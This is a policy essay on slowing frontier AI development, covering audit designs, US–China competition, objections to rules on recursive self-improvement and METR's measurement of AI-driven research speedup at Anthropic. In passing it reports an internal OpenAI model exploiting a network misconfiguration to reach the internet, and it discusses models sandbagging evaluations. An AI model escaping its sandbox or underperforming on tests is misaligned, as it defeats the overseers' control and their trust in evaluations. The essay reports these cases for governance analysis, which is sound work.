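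Critics doubt Anthropic's sincerity. When the company raised the idea of a pause in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that Amodei probably wanted to keep going at full speed. Karpf (2026) points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Parekh notes that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the November announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors do not seem to have regarded the announced delay as a serious sacrifice.

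Karpf's complaint about enforcement is harder to answer. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Banks listen to those supervisors because the government can punish a bank severely, but the evaluators Anthropic has invited in have no such power behind them. Amodei's legislation would give them some. The November essay also concedes that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because a single company that didn't regulate itself could put the public at risk.

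Anthropic's interest does not make the argument wrong, and neither the Future of Life Institute nor the AI Futures Project, a research group that has published the most detailed pacing proposals, has models to sell. But that interest is a good reason for someone else to settle the details. A wait that applied equally to everyone would tend to preserve the current order among developers, in which Anthropic is near the top. Opponents of new rules argue that such rules favour large firms in general. The wait's effect would also depend heavily on which models count as "significantly" more capable, since a developer could try to improve its models in steps too small to trigger it.

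### What an auditor would have to check

The AI Futures Project responded to the employees' letter within about a week. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes four options, which differ greatly in what they would require of the people enforcing them.

The simplest way to slow development is a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, including models that developers use only internally. A government could require developers to spend all their computing power on running existing models for outside customers. An auditor would then only have to confirm that the machines were doing nothing else. Lifland and colleagues regard a pause as a stopgap until a government can set rules that let training resume.

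A less drastic rule would set minimum shares for how a developer uses its computing power. In one example, at least 70% goes to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive internal access would check the allocation. They would struggle to distinguish safety research from capability research, because one experiment can serve both purposes, so they would instead check that the developer had published the code and results of its safety work, as the rule would require with limited exceptions. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would then be funding discoveries that its competitors got for free. Auditors would also need to see test results for internal models and watch for models trained to underperform on the tests.

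Another option is to cap the capability of the models that a developer may use for AI research, for example by allowing only those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This waiting period is at least three times as long as Amodei's. The auditor has to judge whether what a model is doing counts as conducting or assisting AI research. Lifland and colleagues think this is feasible with some trial and error, though exemptions for safety research would make it easier to cheat. One attraction is that the public would probably get to use a model before the developer could use it to build the next one. At present, developers often get to use their models before the public does.

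Finally, a government could set a maximum level of risk. Embedded evaluators would estimate the danger from a company's operations over some future period, and the company would have to keep the weighted average of their estimates below a limit. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. They admit that this is enormous compared with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They derive the 1% by supposing that development at full speed carries a 75% chance of an AI takeover and that American regulation alone could cut this to about 40%. These numbers are illustrative, but real assessors would have to make similar estimates, with no record of past catastrophes to check them against.

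In August the group considered a risk limit the ideal, but by November it had published a strong argument against relying on one now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe, and that assessors under commercial pressure would probably approve dangerous models. Amodei's plan to block models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities has the same weakness. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would rather limit the computing power used for AI research.

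Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting capabilities research to 15% of a developer's computing power. Developers would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine a cap, which slows progress immediately, with a waiting period, which has more effect later.

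Waiting periods seem to need the same audited records. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a developer could evade almost any limit on research by doing the restricted work on machines that nobody monitors. An embedded evaluator might see every official research project at a company and still miss an unofficial one. A law based on Amodei's principles would therefore have to let evaluators see how the company uses all its computing power, wherever the machines are.

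### Would a limit hand the lead to China?

A rule that binds only American companies would give foreign ones a chance to catch up, and Chinese companies are the closest. If one of them took the lead, the most capable models would be outside American oversight, which would defeat the rule's purpose. Amodei rejects a full stop to AI development because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

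The size of the American lead roughly determines how long the United States could slow down on its own. Amodei says the lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, while Lifland and colleagues put it at four to eight. But they estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because much Chinese progress depends on American work. Chinese companies use American algorithms and distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a more capable one. If American progress slowed, they would have less to copy.

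Chinese developers would also have less to steal if American developers slowed down. American developers cannot yet protect their models against a determined government, so if they raced to build superhuman AI, China could steal it almost immediately. Lifland and colleagues think that slowing down while improving security might even leave the United States further ahead. This is a good reply to the assumption that every month of delay shortens the American lead by a month. It is weaker if Chinese developers would do more original research once they had less to copy, and nobody can be sure how fast they would go.

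Amodei's main reply is to slow China too. In the November essay, he supports blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off remote access to data centres and cracking down on distillation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) identifies three bills he backs for this purpose: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Anthropic credits existing export controls, along with American and allied innovation, for the democracies' lead in computing power. These controls also hold back Anthropic's foreign competitors, so the company has a commercial interest in them too.

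If computing power is what counts, the United States may be able to slow AI development without permanently losing its lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, rather than being a few months ahead in research. As AI takes over more of the research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, which should help it recover lost ground. Parrack considers several ways this could go wrong, including export controls failing and China pooling its chips when American companies could not. If five American developers divided the country's chips equally, each would have less than twice as many as a pooled Chinese project.

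Lifland and colleagues add that the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. This approach would have its own response lag, because American officials would first have to notice China's progress, and they could easily miss a model that a Chinese developer was using only internally.

An agreement with China would avoid much of this difficulty. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the United States could gain at most a year or so by acting alone, but years and potentially decades through an international agreement. In his November essay, Amodei says little about agreements between states and implies that good choices at home could make the risks very small. In reply, Lifland argues that making superintelligent AI safe will probably take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly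 to convince China that the United States is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed.

Governments have so far done little that would bind AI developers. The White House took steps in September toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline could speed up detection but would not limit anyone's research. IFP wants the United States to use its existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify compliance. It also wants national AI institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, to work together on both. Also in September, a group of heads of state called for international management of AI risks. Brakel said this was the first time heads of state had recognised that companies could not manage the risks alone.

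None of these efforts settles how one country would check another's data centres. Auditors inside an American company can read its records and question its staff, but China may not allow American inspectors to do the same. Brakel wants governments to invest in hardware that could verify what chips are doing. Lifland and colleagues think that without such preparation, each side might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while to convince the other that it was complying. An agreement could also leave both countries with large stocks of computing power they were not using to improve AI. If the agreement collapsed, development could resume at a much faster pace than before.

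## The case against new rules aimed at self-acceleration

Some opponents of new rules on self-acceleration expect AI research to advance quickly. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, predicted in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (Foundation for American Innovation, February 2026) that within a year or two each leading developer's effective workforce would grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands, most of it AI. But for now he opposes safety standards for this work, because he doubts that policymakers could design good ones. Other sceptics object that nobody can define what the rules would restrict, that AI changes society much more slowly than it changes laboratories, or that the rules would mainly benefit the companies asking for them.

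### Where ordinary coding help ends

Representative Ro Khanna wants to ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist, according to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026). An engineer who could be prosecuted under such a law would need to know what counts as self-improving. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, or letting the agent run experiments and pick the best results, would count. Lorica is not sure what a ban would prohibit without a clear and enforceable definition.

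Lorica distinguishes a bounded improvement from one that improves the process of making further improvements. The distinction is sensible, but a single change can be both. An agent that makes a training pipeline 5% faster has made a bounded improvement, and the pipeline may then train a model that is better at speeding up pipelines.

An OpenAI employee has said that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments under human direction, according to *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026). The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* gives a narrow definition of recursive self-improvement that requires full automation with no human intervention. A law that used this definition would exempt OpenAI, and any company could stay exempt by having someone approve the research plan once a week. Lawmakers could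 require the approval to be meaningful, but *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), which came out of a workshop of 20 experts, found the criteria for what counts as meaningful unclear.

A broad definition can cover too much. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence rather than self-improvement, but it illustrates the problem. It defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that today's leading models already qualify, and the maximum sentence is 20 years.

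Salvaggio raises the more basic difficulty of defining the "self" in self-improvement. Whether a system is improving itself depends on where the lawmaker draws its boundary. Claude writing code for a later Claude is not self-improvement if the self is one trained model, but if the self is the company's whole system of models, tools and engineers, it has been improving itself for years.

*Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, tries to draw this line directly. It defines recursive self-improvement as a process in which an AI system becomes able to improve its own architecture, training process or code so that it is "meaningfully more capable", and then uses the improved version to make further improvements. Because the definition requires a second round, a single bug fix would not count. But it doesn't specify how large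 a gain is meaningful, so an inspector would have no threshold to measure against. It also sets no minimum for how much of the work the AI must do, so Anthropic's present use of Claude might already meet it.

In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, part of the same project, Jackson also asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards. That is a better question for a regulator, because an inspector can check what a model has permission to change and who has to approve the change. The institute announced the project in August with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement. Even so, it acknowledges in the announcement, *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), that there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring or a pause. The project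 has therefore not yet produced a workable legal definition, and the sceptics are right that a ban on "recursive self-improvement" would be very hard to enforce today.

Agencies and courts could work out the meaning over time, as they do with many vague terms, but that might take years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed it, the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled.

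A law can also avoid the term. The waiting period in Amodei's plan depends on whether a model is new and significantly more capable, and a cap on computing power depends on what the machines are doing. Lorica thinks requiring developers to evaluate internal models before using them to build successors is practical in principle, and calls short delays for safety testing a reasonable compromise. He is less convinced by proposals that the public should use a model for three to nine months first, because public use may not reveal the risks of giving it a laboratory's research tools. The definition argument is therefore strong against a ban but much weaker against tests and short waits.

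Lawmakers could also regulate by degree. A Chinese proposal, Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), has five levels:

| Level | What the AI does | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary help with research and coding | Nothing extra |
| 2 | Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal | Isolation and logs |
| 3 | Proposes hypotheses and changes structure | Limited access to resources, outside tests |
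| 4 | Most of the development process | A special licence, continuous audit |
| 5 | Full recursive self-improvement | No unsupervised development |

The proposal would also split up the stages of the loop so that no single system could control all of them. An auditor could check this without deciding what recursive self-improvement is. The weak point is the boundary between levels 3 and 4, because a developer whose model writes most of the code but chooses few of the research questions could argue for either level.

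No trigger for new rules is perfect. *Recursive self-improvement is three different things* describes gains from better scaffolding, the software that divides up a model's tasks and coordinates its work. The underlying model stays the same, so a waiting period that starts with a new model would miss these gains.

### How fast AI reaches everyone else

Even a perfect definition would not persuade someone who thinks laboratories' speed is the wrong thing to regulate. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which it calls normal technologies even though both transformed society. Its claim that AI is also a normal technology is partly a description of current AI, partly a prediction and partly advice on how to treat it.

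Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing a method from building products with it and from the spread of those products. In the slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan uses the example of language models. The models are the invention, an AI code editor is a product, and people who make simple apps with the editor are early adopters. In the last stage, habits and organisations adapt. Automating AI R&D speeds up the invention of methods, but the later stages depend on people learning new skills and changing how they work, which better models do not necessarily speed up. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption trails capability by decades.

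Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect recursive self-improvement to be an exception. According to O'Reilly, Narayanan pointed to slow adoption of ChatGPT's reasoning models, which fewer than 1% of free users and fewer than 7% of paying users were using on a given day. These figures are more than a year old, and chatbot use can change much faster than the way a hospital works. Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their view, though. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they defend the essay against misreadings and announce a book they planned to finish in late 2026.

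If they are right, oversight has more time than the acceleration factor suggests. A rule on how hospitals use AI to read scans relies on assumptions about hospitals, so it can stay useful through several generations of models. In the earlier test, *T* depends on adoption and barely shrinks when laboratories speed up. This is a good argument about jobs, schools and medicine. In support of it, the journalist Derek Thompson notes that radiologists' employment and wages were still rising.

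Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on slow adoption, so it is much less convincing about AI research itself, where self-acceleration happens. There the developer is both the inventor and the first user, so adoption can be very fast. Anthropic handed most of its coding to Claude in little more than a year. Regulation also causes some of the slow adoption they describe, but nobody has to approve an AI system before a research team uses it.

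Some dangers also do not depend on public adoption. Lorica recounts that in September an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited access to the internet, and that OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. Criminals may adopt a new capability sooner than the organisations they attack, and the AI Security Institute warns that faster research could bring forward capabilities useful for cyber and biological attacks. Slow adoption gives society time to adjust to useful products, but it offers little protection against a laboratory accident or an attacker who needs only one copy of a model.

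### Who gains from the rules

Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or part of it, gets regulation to serve its own interests. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and now a leader of the president's science and technology council, has repeatedly accused Anthropic of it. *David Sacks Calls Out Anthropic's Regulatory Plot* (2026), from the conservative advocacy group MRC Free Speech America, quotes him describing a "regulatory capture strategy" to make companies ask Washington's permission before they release models or sell chips. Sacks allowed that Anthropic's motive might be ideological.

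In September, after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could slow down whenever they liked. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he objected to what they wanted in return, which he described as a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and an approval process that would override product liability. He also told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Together, these complaints make a serious argument, because politicians want rules quickly in a scare and the companies with the most expertise have drafts ready.

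Sacks suggested instead that the two companies simply agree not to build superintelligence, but an agreement between competitors to hold back a product can break antitrust law. If either company slowed down on its own, it would risk losing customers to the other. The charge of regulatory capture concerns who gains from a rule, and a rule that helps Anthropic could still make AI safer.

Some people who favor regulation make the same charge. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks the president is foolish to say AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Lorica thinks regulators need the laboratories' technical help but should not let them write their own rules. He recalls that before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many shaky mortgage securities got top ratings. Any AI evaluator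 that depends on developers for money or future access has the same conflict of interest.

The usual reply is that the duties fall mainly on the largest firms. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's June framework places its obligations on developers of the most capable models. Amodei's November outline applies only to companies at or near the frontier. A company trying to burden small rivals would not normally ask for rules that exempt them.

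That reply fails if the boundary is too low. In October Sacks attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. He said it would treat models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as frontier models and would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Leading models now use about 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, so a company could fall under the rules with about 1% of that computing power. Assessments and audits cost roughly the same whatever a company's revenue, so they would hurt a small company more. If Sacks describes the draft correctly, he is right to criticize the threshold, and the remedy is to raise it as leading models use more computing power.

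A higher threshold would not remove the problem entirely. A challenger would first become subject to the rules just as it became a real competitor, and by then the leaders would have spent years building compliance teams. The leaders would also have more influence over what the tests measure.

Developers can gain an advantage without any law, too. Anthropic made Fable 5 less effective for customers whose requests target frontier AI development, citing the ability of recent models to speed up their own development. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard's objection that a company calling for a slowdown should also bar its own staff from using its best model. Otherwise the company keeps advancing while others fall behind. Howard would rather open up self-improvement to everyone than slow it down. Anthropic's later 14-day wait addresses his objection only slightly, because two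 weeks is a short delay.

### The cost of acting too early

In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Ball is sceptical that policymakers could yet design good rules to fill the gaps in oversight, though he does not accuse anyone of bad faith. He concedes that society relies mostly on faith in the developers, and he thinks the missing safeguards matter. These include security standards for frontier models and testing requirements for AI systems that other AI systems have engineered.

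A bad rule can last a long time because companies build their procedures around it, consultants make a living from it, and a legislature has to find the votes to repeal it. SB 1047, for example, could have left California with an outdated cost threshold. Regulators can avoid some mistakes by withdrawing a rule before it is final, as American futures regulators did with a proposed rule on automated trading.

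Acting early is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that serious harm arrives before a later and better rule could prevent it, *H* is the harm that an early rule would avert, and *C* is the cost of the early rule's mistakes. If *C* is $20 billion and *H* is $1 trillion, *p* has to exceed 2%. Sceptics think *C* is larger than it looks because mistakes persist, and that early rules would avert less harm than their supporters hope. Those who fear losing control of AI think *H* is so high that even a small *p* justifies acting early.

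Sceptics would meanwhile rely on existing law. Lorica's default is to govern AI applications sector by sector. Sacks prefers product liability, and the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026. This means an injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. A court can decide such a case without defining recursive self-improvement or predicting what the next model will do.

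Relying on existing regulators and lawsuits works best for harms that are visible, limited and easy to trace. Even then, Lorica points out that it can be hard to tell whether the fault lies with the model or with the company deploying it. A more basic problem for self-acceleration is that sector regulators don't control AI development. A medical regulator, for example, can stop a hospital from using a faulty AI system but has no say over how an AI company trains the next one. And suing afterward is little help if the harm is irreversible.

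The philosopher David Collingridge described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know enough about its effects to know what to change. By the time they know, the technology is so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. The legal scholar Gary Marchant and colleagues later wrote about the "pacing problem", the growing gap between new technologies and the law. ("Pacing" here does not mean slowing AI down.) Marchant argued that the gap grows because technologies are developing faster and legislatures, agencies and courts are becoming slower.

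Collingridge's dilemma can support either side. Ball relies on its first half, since nobody yet knows what automated AI research will look like. Amodei relies on the second, because a government that waits to understand automated AI research may find that developers have already handed most of the research to AI.

Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply if they prove wrong. By that standard, incident reporting does well, because it costs little and produces the knowledge that early regulators lack. A 60-day waiting period with an expiry date also does fairly well, since dropping it would restore the old pace, but a permanent ban with prison sentences does badly.

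The same standard applies to doing nothing, and the sceptics' case is weaker there. Governments can easily correct a decision to wait only if they can still act once they have the evidence, and the response lag may leave them too little time. The weight Ball's objection deserves therefore depends heavily on how fast AI research is accelerating.

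## How much AI is speeding up AI research

The best measurement of how fast AI research is accelerating covers a single company. Most of the evaluators in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. AP (2026) left out this limit and reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, a broader claim than METR's.

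### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Their work was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They conducted about fifteen employee interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use Claude for free. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning.

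The public part relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic has its own version, called AECI. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, including models Anthropic has used internally but never released. The scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

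The true uncertainty is wider than that interval, which allows for error in each model's score but not for METR's choice of which models to include (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The index also depends on an assumption about how difficulty varies across tasks, because solving the last few problems on a test might take a small improvement or a very large one. Under other assumptions, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

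When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR did not choose between two possible explanations. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the competitors' scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

One unusually good model could also account for much of the gain. Forum user dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that it fits quite well with a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). If that is right, 1.6 is a better guide to next year than 1.9, because the jump may not happen again. METR thinks its data on newer unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible. Adding those models raised the estimate from about 1.7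 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

METR also warns that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later increase. Benchmark saturation has the opposite effect, because further improvement hardly shows once models solve nearly everything. METR's overall judgement considered both the index and the redacted evidence. The team was not unanimous, and said it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

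### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

A factor of 1.9 means Anthropic makes an extra 0.9 years of progress each year. If AI is responsible for 80% of that, it contributes 0.72 years, so AI alone would give a factor of about 1.7.

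This calculation assumes that each cause adds a fixed amount of progress regardless of the others, but in research their effects tend to multiply. If everything except AI produced a factor of 1.18, AI must have multiplied that by 1.6 to reach 1.9. This is close to the 1.7 that comes from adding, but the two methods can differ much more when causes depend heavily on each other, as researchers and the computers that run their experiments do.

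*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Labour includes work by people and AI, and compute is the computing power available for research. Doubling both raises progress by 100%, but doubling labour alone raises it by 46% and doubling compute alone by 37%, which add up to 83%. The other 17 points appear only when labour and compute increase together, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

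Tadepalli argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, their employer has a strong incentive to give them more compute. Counting that growth in compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. The argument is plausible, but if Anthropic added the compute because AI had made it more useful, AI still indirectly caused the extra progress. METR's 80% figure is also a subjective guess, and Anthropic's staff disagree on the share.

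How much of the speedup comes from AI hardly matters for the timing of rules, because a threshold goes out of date equally fast whatever the cause. It matters more for predicting future progress. Hiring can speed up research only as long as a company can find and absorb good people, while a speedup from AI can produce better models that speed up research again. The source of the speedup also affects which limits would work. If experiments need a lot of compute, a cap like the one Larsen and Dean propose would slow research even when AI does most of the intellectual work.

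### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing the risks of its models, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes its two conditions. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, overall capabilities progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. Automated research must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

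Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August 2026 risk report, which Brinsa quotes, that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests were starting to saturate.

The private version of the report was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2, and Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also considered it plausible that its overall acceleration had exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that describing this as roughly two would have been more informative than describing it as less than two.

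METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In the same week in November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reads METR's results as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it.

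The public evidence cannot settle this, because the gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and because METR and Anthropic use different baselines. METR's baseline is the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's is the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered much. If Anthropic progressed slowly in METR's baseline period, a factor of 1.9 by METR's measure would be lower by Anthropic's.

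Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that the exact speedup was hard to determine. A legislature that adopted this threshold would therefore have to specify the baseline and the index in the rule, and decide what happens when the range of plausible speedups includes the threshold. For an early warning, it makes sense to treat the threshold as crossed in that case, since waiting for certainty would delay the warning.

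### What staff report and what tests find

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls in October, staff voting with emoji estimated, on average, that the company's best internal model had sped up their own work about twelvefold. METR considered the polls very loose evidence.

People generally find it hard to estimate how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) published a survey in which the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR gave reasons to doubt even the lower figures. It had also criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

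Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model made staff about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as a claim that AI helps as much as having every employee do everything, including meetings, four times as fast, and calls a benefit that large very unlikely.

Records of finished work are better evidence than opinions, but they can also be misleading. Kwa (2026) argues that if engineers merge eight times as much code and each line is as good as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output. The assumption about quality is doubtful, because Anthropic, which reported the eightfold figure, says it almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain.

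Researchers can work much faster even when the acceleration factor is much smaller. Progress comes from training compute as well as better algorithms, so Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both experiments and labour. If the two are about equally important, progress grows with the square root of labour, and researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easier discoveries have already been made. That is close to the staff's figure of 12, but the model is rough and the staff's figure comes from an emoji poll, so the match is not strong evidence for either.

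Tests that give AI a research problem are more informative, though their results are mixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results that developers publish alongside new models. AI generally beats people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but it solves few complex debugging problems. These results are hard to put on a common scale, and benchmark questions differ from the problems that come up in training a real model.

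The same review cites a 2025 study by Si and co-authors in which AI's ideas for AI research received high ratings compared with human ones. But in 2026 Trehan and Chopra found weaknesses in how AI carries out research and in its judgement of which ideas are worth pursuing.

None of this contradicts METR's estimate. These tests measure what AI can do alone, whereas METR measured the progress of a company in which people and AI work together. METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". The weaknesses are therefore good evidence against full automation today but little evidence against a speedup by a factor of 2.

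### When the feedback sustains itself

AI research could run at twice its old speed without continuing to accelerate. Each discovery tends to make the next one harder, so a laboratory that puts in the same effort every year usually progresses more slowly over time. The acceleration can sustain itself only if the research capacity added by better AI more than offsets the rising difficulty.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the process with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. When the number is above 1, small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next, and when it is below 1, their effect dies away. The number does not necessarily rise above 1 at a particular level of capability. The compounding can also stop if further improvements become harder to make.

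Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI is to this point. They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which triples when developers learn to train an equally capable model with a third of the computing power. If the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed, the acceleration sustains itself when a 1% rise in efficiency increases the monthly gain in efficiency by more than 1%. At exactly 1%, efficiency grows by a constant percentage each month, and below 1%, that percentage falls over time.

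Their condition has three parts:

*r* × *k* × *s* > 1

- *r* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so *r* is about 1. If ideas become harder to find, *r* falls.
- *k* measures how much a model's score on the Epoch index rises with efficiency. It is about 6.5 on a logarithmic scale, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points.
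- *s* is the proportional gain in research productivity from each extra point.

With *r* at 1 and *k* at 6.5, *s* has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. In the past, developers had to triple their research effort each year to keep efficiency tripling. AI could replace that extra effort if the 7 points from one tripling made research about three times as productive, which requires a gain of roughly 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over 7 points, a 9% gain per point does not quite double productivity, so the feedback is not yet strong enough to replace the extra effort.

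This result could easily be wrong. The 9% comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, and it appears to be rising. *r* is also uncertain. One estimate the paper lists has efficiency growing tenfold a year. If research effort still only triples, *r* is about 2.1 and the required gain falls to about 7% per point, so 9% would already be enough. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, *r* is lower and the required gain is larger.

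In their July 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call this calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration in AI research could also fade. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot could greatly speed up the harvest while there is low-hanging fruit, then help much less. Some improvements also have a ceiling. If the code that runs a model's calculations already gets 50% of a chip's possible performance, even a perfect programmer can only double its speed. AI might also become much better at research with easily checked answers without improving as much at other work.

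### Compute as a bottleneck

A researcher with ten times as many ideas still needs compute to test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If clever choices cannot replace experiments, additional AI researchers will mostly wait for compute.

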